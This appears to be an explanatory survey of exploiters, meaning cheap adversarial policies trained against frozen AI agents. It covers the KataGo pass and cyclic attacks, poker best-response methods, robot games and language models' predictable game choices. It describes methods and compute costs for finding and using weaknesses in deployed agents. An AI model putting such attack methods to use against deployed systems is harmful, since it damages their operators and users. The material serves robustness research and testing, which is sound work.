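# Cheap specialized exploiters against expensive deployed AI agents

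## Why a fixed agent can be cheaper to beat than to build

An AI agent can be very strong on average and still lose reliably to an opponent built only to beat it. Such an opponent is called an exploiter, and the agent it targets is the victim. Papers on games often call the exploiter an "adversary" or "adversarial policy". Researchers have studied the problem in board games, video games, simulated robotics, language-model agents and financial markets. The problem matters to anyone who deploys an agent, because an exploiter can cost far less to build than its victim did.

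The best-known case comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an exploiter against KataGo, at that time the strongest publicly available Go program. The exploiter won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet a Go novice on the team beat the exploiter, and when the public played it online for a month, it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. These results don't fit a single ranking of skill, because KataGo beats professionals, the exploiter beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the exploiter.

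### A game small enough to check by hand

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. It is fixed if it does not change during the attack. A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors, at one point a round, is a convenient example. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The exploiter's three possible replies earn the following:

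| Exploiter plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response to a given opponent is the strategy that earns the most against it. Here it is to play paper every time, which takes 0.25 points a round from the victim. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, and in this game both players choose each move a third of the time. The equilibrium player breaks even against every opponent, including the rock-heavy victim, against which its three moves earn 0, 0.25 and −0.25 and so average zero. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, writes that in two-player zero-sum games generally, an equilibrium player who alternates sides cannot lose on average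 but may fail to exploit even gross mistakes.

Exploitability measures how much a policy leaves on the table for a best response. Write u(ρ, π) for what a player using policy ρ earns on average against a victim using π, and v* for what that player would earn if both sides played perfectly. Then

exploitability(π) = max over ρ of u(ρ, π) − v*

In rock-paper-scissors v* is zero, so the rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.25. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) average exploitability over both sides of a game when the sides differ. They also point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The two programs differ in how much work it takes to find the winning line, which is the reason to measure the work needed to produce an exploiter as well as whether it wins.

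Always-paper beats the rock-heavy player by 0.25 points a round, the rock-heavy player beats always-scissors by 0.25, and always-scissors beats always-paper by a full point. The same circle appears in Go, where the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the exploiter. Such games are called non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C can beat A.

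An exploiter can cost less to train than its victim only because games can be non-transitive. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define a transitive game as one where every agent has a rating f and the result of a match is the difference, f(A) − f(B). In such a game, the agent with the highest rating is the best response to every victim. Beating a victim would then mean being better than it at the game, and there is no obvious reason why training a better agent should cost less. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, where an agent's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. The exploiter's cost advantage has to come from the cyclic part. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that if somebody found a more efficient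 way to train a strong Go player, it might well beat KataGo, but they would hesitate to class that as an attack.

### From two players to one

Building a strong player is awkward because the right policy depends on the opponent's policy, which depends in turn on one's own. Holding the victim fixed removes the circularity. Take a game in which, in each state s, the exploiter picks an action a and the victim picks an action b. The rules then give a probability T(t | s, a, b) that the next state is t, and a reward r(s, a, b) for the exploiter. A victim with fixed policy π chooses b in state s with probability π(b | s), and training the exploiter does nothing to change that number. So the exploiter can average over the victim's choices:

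T′(t | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(t | s, a, b)

r′(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

where both sums run over the victim's actions b. No second decision-maker appears on the left-hand side of either line. The victim has become part of the environment, like gravity in a physics simulation. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard problem of reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Rock-paper-scissors has only one state, and r′ is the right-hand column of the table. A learner with no notion of strategy that tries each move two hundred times against the rock-heavy victim, and keeps whichever earned most, will settle on paper nearly every time.

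Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set the problem up this way for simulated robots and solved it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an off-the-shelf learning algorithm. The exploiter never needs to know π, because playing against the victim produces samples from it. Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a fixed victim by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing makes the agent predictable to everyone, not only its owner. Later work has mostly kept the assumption, as Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) note in *Imitating Opponent to Win*.

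Fixing the opponent may, by itself, save surprisingly little training. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) compares how many games a learner needs in the worst case, when the game is small enough to list every state. Ignoring factors for precision and length of play, a single-agent problem with S states and A actions takes on the order of S × A games. Finding an equilibrium between players with A and B actions takes at least S × (A + B), and one of the paper's algorithms comes close to that. If both players have equally many actions, the saving is a factor of two. Neural networks may not follow these bounds, and a fixed opponent is easier to train against than a changing one. Still, halving KataGo's training budget would not bring it down to 14%, so most of the saving must have another source.

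### Where the rest of the saving comes from

The bounds assume that the learner has to get every state right, but an exploiter does not. A Go program has to play soundly in any position an opponent might produce, while its exploiter needs only one kind of position that the program misplays and a way to steer the game there. Wang and colleagues argue that every Go program must have such weak spots, because Go is too complex for perfect play to be computationally feasible. KataGo's weak spot was a large ring of its own stones, which it kept rating as safe until just before the exploiter captured it. Since a fixed victim repeats its mistakes, the exploiter can use the same weakness in every later game.

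Someone building an exploiter also doesn't have to pay for general skill. In one of the robot games that Gleave and colleagues used, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Their exploiter won 86% of games as the blocker without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner's policy played badly when it saw them. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the exploiter 99% of the time, even though hiding it made the runner worse against a normal blocker (it then lost 78% of games, up from 47%). The exploiter had learned almost nothing about blocking. The weakness was narrow and somebody had to search for it, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

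The victim also supplies the training environment. In Wang and colleagues' method, called victim-play, the exploiter plays repeatedly against the frozen victim and learns only from its own moves, so every game gives it information about the opponent it has to beat. KataGo's developers had to train a strong opponent from scratch over a very long run, and the attackers could use the result of that training as their opponent. Because the KataGo project publishes its earlier versions, they could also train the exploiter against weaker ones first.

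All of this concerns zero-sum games, where agents are, if anything, harder to exploit. Czempin and Gleave (2022) observe in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that a victim trained where cooperation pays may have learned to cooperate in ways that an opponent can abuse.

### Why self-play leaves weaknesses behind

KataGo learned by self-play, playing against copies of itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-play tends to find easy exploits, which training then closes. The hope that an enormous number of these games would also expose every other weakness depends on transitivity. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

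Training each version of an agent only to beat the previous one can make it more exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a rock-heavy player is always-paper. The best response to that is always-scissors, then always-rock, then always-paper again. Each version beats the last, but exploitability rises from 0.25 to 1 with the first replacement and stays there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the usual remedy, fictitious self-play, which trains each new version against a mixture of all the earlier ones. This requires many games against opponents too weak for the agent to learn much from.

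Self-play is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium even when both players see the whole board, as in Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that it provably converges in zero-sum games with perfect information, but Schmid shows that this requires each best response to be optimal even in positions that the current opponent never lets arise. Otherwise, the sequence of best responses can cycle forever, even in a tiny perfect-information game. A training run on Go probably could not meet this condition, because self-play gathers its experience from the positions it reaches. An exploiter would benefit from steering the game into the positions that training neglected.

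Experiments in smaller games fit this account. In *GARIP* (2026), a fresh opponent trained against a frozen self-play agent. As self-play went on, the opponent's win rate fell from 52% to 35% to 28% in a game without cycles, but stayed at 79% in Connect Four, also a game of perfect information. In *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark that includes the arcade game Street Fighter, a PPO exploiter eventually won more than half its games against agents from every two-player training method compared.

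The attack on KataGo is hard to reconcile with a reasonable argument that such weaknesses should fade as agents improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that cycles, in which each strategy beats the one before and the first beats the last, are common among middling strategies and rarer among the best. The paper proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but they are poor ones. In the strict form of the hypothesis, strategies fall into layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. A cycle cannot cross layers, so KataGo, its exploiter and the amateur who beats the exploiter would all have to share one. The hypothesis may still be roughly right about agents that are all trying to play well, but it does not show that a strong agent is safe from a weak one with a single trick.

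### Where the argument stops

A single-agent problem can still be too large to solve exactly. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, which Timbers and colleagues call barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em poker, with about 10^14 decision points, and intractable for no-limit hold'em (about 10^160) or Go (about 10^170). Practical exploiters are therefore approximate best responses, found by search or learning. Their winnings give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit.

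A victim with memory can be much harder to exploit. If its choices depend on everything that has happened so far, the reduction still works in principle, with the whole history counted as the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of play. Bai and colleagues prove that learning a best response to such a victim can be as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. In the worst case, then, beating a fixed opponent is harder than finding the equilibrium. For example, if the victim errs only after one particular combination of earlier moves, the exploiter gets no hint from having half of it right, as with a combination lock. Whether deployed agents are this hard to exploit is an empirical question, and KataGo evidently was not.

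No amount of computation helps against a victim that plays an equilibrium policy, because even the best response earns only v*. Nobody has such a policy for a game the size of Go, so in practice the exploiter's advantage depends on how long the victim stays fixed and how hard its weakness is to find. An update to the victim changes T′ and r′, and the exploiter has to relearn some or all of its policy. If relearning takes longer than the interval between updates, the exploiter may never gain enough to justify its training, even if that training takes little computation. Finding a weakness can take a lot of computation even when the victim never changes. A newly initialized exploiter loses almost every game against a strong victim, and if it is rewarded only for winning, it has nothing to learn from until its first win.

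## Estimating how exploitable a fixed agent is

In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response to a fixed policy by working backwards through the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. The rules give the value of each finished game. If the victim is to move, a position is worth the average of the positions that can follow, weighted by the victim's probabilities. If the exploiter is to move, it is worth the best of them. Repeating this back to the opening gives the most any opponent could win, and subtracting v* gives the victim's exploitability. If the calculation covers both seats of a zero-sum game, it doesn't require solving for v*, because the two players' values cancel.

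Hidden information makes this harder. A poker player can't choose one action against an opponent's aces and another against a pair of twos, because the two situations look the same. So the exact method groups the positions that the exploiter can't tell apart and weights each by how likely the victim is to have reached it with those cards. It then picks the action that earns the most on average across the group.

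Either way, the computer has to cover the whole game tree. Researchers have done this for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where a player never has more than three possible actions. In the no-limit game, a player can bet any number of chips, so a single situation can allow thousands of actions. That game has 10^160 decision points, and a machine checking a trillion per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30 of them. For years, no-limit researchers therefore had to rely on tournaments, which only rank programs against each other.

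### Local best response in poker

A program's tournament ranking was a poor guide to how exploitable it was. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested leading programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition against a simple opponent they called local best response.

In hold'em each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. Winnings are usually measured in units of the big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets. The competition's best programs could not solve the full game, so they solved a smaller one that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play they matched each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game.

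Local best response starts by assigning a probability π(h) to each of the 1,326 two-card hands the bot could hold. Whenever the bot takes an action a in situation s, local best response multiplies each π(h) by σ(s, h, a), the probability that the bot would take that action with that hand, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If strong and weak hands are equally likely, and the bot raises with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, then after a raise the probability of a strong hand is 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. The testers can look up σ for every hand because they have the bot's policy.

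The method then needs a value for each of its own options. It uses a rule made by hand for poker, which is to pretend that after its next action nobody will bet again. Let P be the pot, c the chips it must add to stay in, and w its chance of winning if the hand goes to the end. Folding is worth zero, and

value of calling = w · P − (1 − w) · c

If it raises by a chips instead, the bot folds with some probability f, which its policy supplies. Otherwise the chance of winning changes to w′, because the bot has kept only the hands that it would not fold:

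value of raising = f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)]

Local best response takes whichever option has the highest value and never plans a second bet, yet it beat every competition program in the test. It won several big blinds a hand, so these bots were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand immediately, which loses only 0.75. Slumbot, the runner-up in the 2016 competition, had lost to the winner by about 0.012 big blinds a hand. Its largest loss to local best response was 4.02, more than three hundred times as much. Most of the losses came from treating different hands as the same, and much less came from the restricted bet sizes. The leading entrants all approximated an equilibrium in much the same way, so their matches created no incentive to search for one another's mistakes.

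The value rule limits what local best response can find. Lisý and Bowling tested the method on a player that always calls. The best strategy against this player is to wait for the last card, then bet everything if the chance of winning is above half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, that earns about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won only 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead, often before all the cards were out. When they made it wait until the third round before betting, it won 49.

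### Learning the best response

A hand-made rule has to be invented again for every game. The approximate best response of Timbers and colleagues, an algorithm named ISMCTS-BR, replaces it with a neural network that learns from play against the victim. The network has two outputs, an estimate of who will win from a given position and a set of recommended moves. Before each of the exploiter's moves, the algorithm runs a search:

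1. It uses the victim's policy and Bayes' rule to work out how likely each hidden state is, given everything the exploiter has seen, and draws one at random with those probabilities.
2. From there it simulates the game forward. On its own turns it favors moves that have done well so far, that the network recommends or that it has seldom tried. On the victim's turns it takes a move from the victim's own policy.
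3. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the result, or the rules supply it if the game is over. The algorithm adds that result to the running average of each move that led there.
4. After a set number of simulations, it chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

In step 2, an ordinary game program assumes that its opponent will reply well. Using the victim's real replies instead lets the search find lines that work only because the victim makes mistakes. An older form of this search ignores the exact probabilities in step 1 and can miss the best response however long it runs. Go and chess have no hidden information, so step 1 is unnecessary for them.

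After each batch of games the network's weights θ change so as to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, v the predicted one, π(a) the share of simulations that tried move a, and p(a) the network's recommendation for it. The last term, with a small constant c, keeps the weights from growing large. The network learns to recommend what the search preferred, which gives the next search a better start.

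Timbers and colleagues first tested the algorithm on victims whose exploitability they could compute. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, it earned 98% of what an exact best response earns against random play, and at least 99% against simple rules such as always calling. Against rough approximations of an equilibrium in two other games, Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, it earned between 95% and 99.9%. Limit hold'em was harder, and the algorithm earned about 90% of the exact figure against random play, though local best response earned only 65%. In chess, a club player would beat a victim that moves at random nearly every time, but the algorithm fell about a tenth short of the maximum against one.

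Results against Slumbot give the best comparison of the two methods, since both were used to attack it. Timbers and colleagues had to use a reconstruction of the 2016 program, so the comparison is not exact.

| Method | Actions it could take | Big blinds won per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Fold or call | 0.52 |
| Local best response | 56 bet sizes | 0.76 |
| ISMCTS-BR | Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | 1.26 |
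| Local best response, no betting before round three | 56 bet sizes | 3.76 |
| Local best response, no betting before round three | Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | 4.02 |

The learned exploiter did better than the hand-made one until someone who knew poker set the hand-made one to wait. After that change, the learned exploiter found less than a third as much exploitability as the hand-made one. It also needed a lot of compute. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play games and four older TPUs to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps, an eighth of the number in the AlphaZero recipe that Timbers and colleagues followed.

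They used that method to train two Go programs, which differed only in how the network learned to judge positions. The weaker program won 23% of its games against the stronger. When the exploiter was trained directly against each program, it won about 20% of games against the weaker and 40% against the stronger, so the better player looked easier to exploit. They then trained the exploiter in stages, starting against a victim limited to one simulation per move and increasing the limit to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. AlphaZero-style programs use these simulations to look ahead before each move, and they play worse with fewer of them. By the end of this training, the exploiter's win rate was around 90%.

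### Searching to a limited depth

ISMCTS-BR needs a long training run for every new victim. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) wanted a response that a player could compute during the game from an existing model of the opponent. In a large game, that means searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest.

Earlier methods that searched only a limited number of moves ahead estimated the value of the rest of the game by assuming that both sides would play it perfectly. An exploiter using this estimate misses any mistakes the victim makes after the search stops. For example, if an opening bet always leads the victim to blunder six moves later but the search stops after five, the exploiter will undervalue the bet.

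Milec and colleagues instead end the search at the depth limit by having each player pick one complete strategy for the rest of the game from a short list. A table gives the payoff for each pair of choices. The victim's list contains only the model of how it actually plays, so the payoffs reflect its later mistakes. In poker and the board game Battleship, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents whose mistakes came after the depth limit.

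The method aims to exploit the opponent while limiting the damage if its model of the opponent is wrong. It assumes that the opponent matches the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. To measure exploitability, one would set p to one, which leaves a plain best response. Even then, the exploiter can choose only among the few continuations on its own list, which may not include a better one.

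### Small opponents for recent agents

A very small network is enough to exploit some victims. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built Solly, an agent that plays a reduced form of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player holds three digits, each 1, 2 or 3, and the players bid on how often a digit occurs across all the hands. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each opponent one unit if it was wrong.

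Solly learned from billions of hands of self-play. The exploiters needed far less training. Each was a network with three layers of 64 units, trained against a frozen copy of Solly for a million steps, which is well under 1% of the number of hands Solly learned from. In the two-player game, the exploiter had a modest edge. Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands, and the exploiter won 12 units per hundred hands, with a standard error of 3. Elite human players, including former Salomon Brothers traders, did slightly better than even against Solly, but over 100 hands that could easily be luck. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, lost to Solly over 1,000 hands.

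In the three-player game, each exploiter faced two copies of Solly. Exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round against a version from early in training and about 0.25 against later ones, out of a possible two. Self-play was evidently removing weaknesses here, whereas in Connect Four more of it left the victim just as easy to beat. One reason may be that Solly's learning algorithm is designed to settle on an equilibrium in two-player games instead of cycling. Three copies of Solly would average zero, so the 0.25 measures how much one player can gain by playing differently from Solly. It does not measure distance from perfect play, because with three players even an equilibrium policy can lose to opponents who depart from it.

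Dewey and colleagues describe the exploiters' score as a lower bound on exploitability. They tried a network with layers four times as large, and it won no more. The small network's size therefore probably didn't limit the score, but a different learning algorithm or a longer run might still have raised it.

### Predicting a language model

Nobody can list a language model's policy for every situation. For a single question, though, anyone can estimate it by asking many times. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, did this with a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. If both players choose Top or both choose Bottom (Foster labels the second player's options Left and Right), the first player has matched. The payoffs, in multiples of a base prize, are:

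| | Second player: Left | Second player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| First player: Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff. In equilibrium, the first player chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because this makes the second player indifferent between the two options. The second player chooses Left with probability 1/k. Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 and had six models play both roles, in a fresh conversation each time.

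In a one-move game with two options, the exploiter needs no training. It only has to pick the better action against the victim's usual choice. Scoring that action on the same answers used to pick it can overstate the exploiter's gain. If a victim answers the same question at random ten times, an exploiter that bets on the more frequent answer will appear to predict the victim about 62% of the time on average. Foster therefore chose the exploiter's action using a random half of the victim's answers to each prompt and scored it on the other half. The table gives the exploiter's gain as a percentage of what it would earn in equilibrium, with 95% confidence intervals. In one condition, the models could call a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1.

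| Model | Gain without randomizer | Gain with randomizer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

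Without the tool, all six models were predictable enough to exploit. As first player with k at 8, they chose Top in at least 95% of replies, and an opponent who always plays Right against them earns nearly a third more than in equilibrium. Nemotron was even more exploitable as second player. It chose Left in 47% of replies, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium, and a first player who always plays Top against that mix earns more than double the equilibrium payoff.

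Averages can also hide predictability. With k at 2, Gemma 4 as first player always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each option first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose Top exactly half the time over 1,440 replies, which looks like perfect mixing. An opponent who knows the order can predict every choice. Foster's fitted opponent has that advantage because it picks a separate reply for each version of the prompt. A real opponent who doesn't know the order would gain less.

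The randomizer helped the models that used it. In a separate task, Foster told the models which probabilities to follow, and all six came close to those probabilities when they used the randomizer. In the game, they had to decide when to use it. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, while Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions with k at 2 but only 7% with k at 4 or 8. Foster chose this analysis after reading the replies, and no opponent adapted to the models during play. The figures are therefore better evidence that the models are predictable than of how much a real opponent would win.

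### Why a failed search shows little

An exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because no strategy earns more than the best response. The bound holds even if the tester built the exploiter from a crude value rule, a rough copy of the victim's policy or a tip from a poker player, provided that the winnings are measured over enough fresh games rather than predicted by the search. When an exploiter fails, either the victim is hard to exploit or the search was poor, and the tester can't tell which from the score.

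The amount an exploiter wins can be far below the victim's true exploitability. Estimates for Slumbot range from 0.52 to 4.02 big blinds a hand, and the true figure is presumably higher. A change in training took the Go exploiter from winning a minority of games to winning 90% against the same programs. Timbers and colleagues also cite a run of local best response in which the exploiter lost 0.867 big blinds a hand. Exploitability cannot be negative, so we learn nothing about the victim from that result.

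Foster's results for Haiku illustrate the problem. With the randomizer, the fitted opponent made no measurable gain, but it had seen only five replies to each prompt. Foster also calculated how much an opponent that knew Haiku's exact probabilities could gain, and the data are consistent with any gain from zero to 14.3%.

Comparisons between agents are also less reliable. Timbers and colleagues conclude from the win rates of 20% and 40% that the weaker Go program was less exploitable. That may be right, but both numbers are lower limits, and the exploiter may have found one program's weakness sooner. A tester can at least try the search on victims with known weaknesses, as Timbers and colleagues did while developing theirs. However, a search that does well against one victim can still miss much of what it could win from another. Local best response won nearly everything available from a player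 that always calls, but only 24 big blinds a hand from one that mixes calls with random raises. ISMCTS-BR later won 48 a hand from that second player.

### Training effort as a second measure

Even an exact figure would be of limited use in a game like Go, where one hidden flaw can make a strong program as exploitable as one that always resigns. A deterministic program always makes the same move in the same position, so an exploiter that has beaten it once can repeat the game and win every time. In practice, nearly every such program would get the worst possible score.

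Two victims can be about equally exploitable but differ in how long an exploiter takes to learn to beat them. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with one produced by seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Their exact exploitabilities are 1 and 1.01. The exploiter found the second policy harder to beat, as expected, since anyone can beat a player who always folds by staying in the hand. A tester can record the games, learning steps or computation an exploiter needs to reach its first win or a fixed win rate. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is how much an attacker would have to spend.

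The effort measured to beat a victim is an upper limit on the effort required. If one method needs a million games, a better one might need only a thousand. Like a lower limit on exploitability, the measurement can therefore only make the victim look safer than it is. An attacker who trained directly against the full-strength Go programs would have won at most 40% of games, while one who started with a weakened copy would have won 90%. The figure also depends on the attacker being free to run the victim as often as it likes. Timbers and colleagues suggest that developers could reasonably worry less about the worst case if outsiders have little opportunity to probe the agent.

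## What exploiters of game AIs cost compared with their victims

Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters to attack simulated robots, which other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. A timestep is one round of decisions by the two robots. Each exploiter trained for 20 million timesteps, 1.5% to 2.9% as many as its victim, and learned about the victim only by seeing how it acted. Training an exploiter took about eight hours on four processor cores.

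The exploiter that won 86% of its games lying on the ground was one of the more successful ones. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, where falling over loses the match, the exploiters learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle its exploiter. Two other victims lost 62% and 45% of games, which was less often than they lost to ordinary trained opponents. The exploiters did poorly when four-legged robots played the same game. Gleave and colleagues suspect that a victim is easier to confuse when it observes more of its opponent's body, which took 24 numbers to describe for the humanoids and 15 for the four-legged robots.

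The figure of under 3% covers only the best training run. Gleave and colleagues trained five exploiters per victim from different random starting points and kept the best. Together, the five trained for 100 million timesteps, or 7% to 15% of the victim's training. The researchers also tried 100 random combinations of training settings on two of the games. If each trial ran for the full 20 million timesteps, this search took at least 2 billion, more than any victim had trained for. An attacker with many targets could reuse the results of one search, since Gleave and colleagues used the same settings against all eleven victims.

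### Training against a frozen KataGo

The costs of the attack on KataGo are reported in much more detail. Like other AlphaZero-style programs, KataGo runs simulations, known as visits, before each move. With a single visit, it plays the move its neural network recommends, at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked, the strongest available in mid-2022, becomes superhuman at around 128 visits.

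The exploiter had the same basic design but a far smaller network, which takes about a forty-eighth of the computation to evaluate a position. It searched with 600 visits per move. On its own turns within the search, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average estimated result of the lines already searched through c, and P(c) is the probability that the exploiter's network gives to c. N and N(c) count the positions searched so far from the current position and from c, and α is a constant. The second term draws the search toward promising moves that it has neglected. As in ISMCTS-BR, the search uses the victim's own replies, here taken straight from its network.

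That shortcut treats the victim as if it never looked ahead. Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that runs the victim's full search at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation in the exploiter's search by the victim's number of visits, so they trained with the shortcut. The shortcut probably lost them some games. A Go expert on the team studied ten of the exploiter's defeats and found four in which it failed to capture the decisive group when it could have, in some cases because it expected the victim not to defend.

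The exploiter's network started from random weights. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could run KataGo's network but not see its weights, which ruled out starting from a copy. They also expected a random start to encourage the search for weaknesses, whereas a copy might just become a slightly better Go player. The early losses that come with a random start were less of a problem here because the exploiter used training targets developed for KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's creator, Wu (2019), trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner. With these extra targets, a network can learn which regions it misjudged even from a lost game.

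Wang and colleagues also trained the exploiter against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims, starting with old versions of KataGo, called checkpoints. At first, the exploiter advanced to the next stage when it won more than half its games. The longer of their two curricula had 28 stages. The first eleven used successive checkpoints playing without search. The rest used the newest network and raised its visits from 2 to 131,072, mostly by doubling. In these later stages, the exploiter had to win 75% of its games to advance.

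### The pass attack

The first exploiter took advantage of the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules Wang and colleagues used, every stone left on the board counts as alive, and an empty area counts for a player only if it borders none of the opponent's stones. The exploiter secured one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured most of them but passed before doing so. The exploiter then passed too, which ended the game with its corner as the only large territory that counted. Over 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

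Wang and colleagues answer the objection that KataGo lost on a technicality because human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead. They point out that KataGo had trained under many rule sets, with this one at least as common as any other, and that its network receives the rules as an input. They had also turned off its options for passing as a human would.

Training this exploiter took 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia's V100 chip, where a GPU-day is one chip running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the exploiter used at most 0.13% as many. It may have needed so few because its first opponent was easy to beat. The curriculum began with a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, which, without search, lost every game to an opponent that moved at random. A newly initialized exploiter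 was therefore probably winning almost at once. Even the newest network, playing Black without search, lost 45% of its games to a short script that needed no training and placed stones at random near the edge of the board.

A little search was enough to stop the attack, as the table below shows. Wang and colleagues also added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until its only legal moves left are inside territory it cannot lose. The pass exploiter then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 46% of its games against the unpatched one. The team explains on its web page *Pass attack* that it added the rule to keep later exploiters from getting stuck on the same trick.

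### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched KataGo produced a second exploiter, which won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. This exploiter also beat the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass exploiter's win rate | Cyclic exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 15.3%, or 87.8% if it simulates KataGo's full search | – |
| 16 | 8%, simulating KataGo's full search | – |
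| 32 or more | About 0% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97.3%, or 95.7% against the patched version |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the true figures could be ten percentage points higher or lower. Either way, extra search is not a practical defense. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

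This exploiter took 2,223.2 GPU-days to train, which is 14.0% of KataGo's training compute and 109 times what the pass attack used. The passing rule explains only part of that increase, because the second exploiter also had to learn to beat KataGo with search. The compute it needed to beat KataGo without search gives a fairer comparison. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that the exploiter could first beat the newest network without search after 164 GPU-days, eight times as many as the pass attack took.

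| GPU-days spent on the cyclic exploiter | Share of KataGo's 15,881 | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 1.0% | Beat the newest network without search |
| 749.6 | 4.7% | Win 64.6% of games at 4,096 visits |
| 1,206.2 | 7.6% | Win 94% at 4,096 visits |
| 2,223.2 | 14.0% | Win 95.7% at 4,096 visits |

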